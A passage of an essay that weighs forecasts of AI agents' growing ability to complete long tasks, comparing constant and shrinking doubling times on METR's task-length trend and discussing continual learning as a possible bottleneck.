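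Whether the doubling time stays constant or shrinks makes little difference in the short run. Going from 16-hour tasks to 167-hour tasks takes about three and a half doublings, which is 14 months if every doubling takes four months, and 12 months if the first takes four and each one after that is 10% shorter than the last. The two assumptions give very different forecasts only for tasks that take years, and there are no tasks that long to test them on.

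The argument from definition shows only where the trend must end if general AI arrives. The argument from general skills is more interesting because it implies that agents will overcome their trouble with long tasks all at once, rather than meet a new obstacle at every length. But it holds only if agents can acquire those skills, which are much the same ones the doubters said were missing. Both NeurIPS agents could plan and take notes, but neither reconsidered and started again when its approach was failing, even though most of a week remained.

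Daniel Kokotajlo makes a similar concession in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. He is scornful of most claims about what current methods can't do, because so many supposed limits have been overcome in the past ten years, but he makes exceptions for learning continually on the job and learning from few examples. He wouldn't be surprised if AI had made only a small part of the progress needed to reach the human level in these areas, though he also thinks it plausible that AI will get there within a few years. If long projects depend on that kind of learning, agents could keep improving at METR's self-contained tasks for some time without becoming able to take over a job that changes from month to month.
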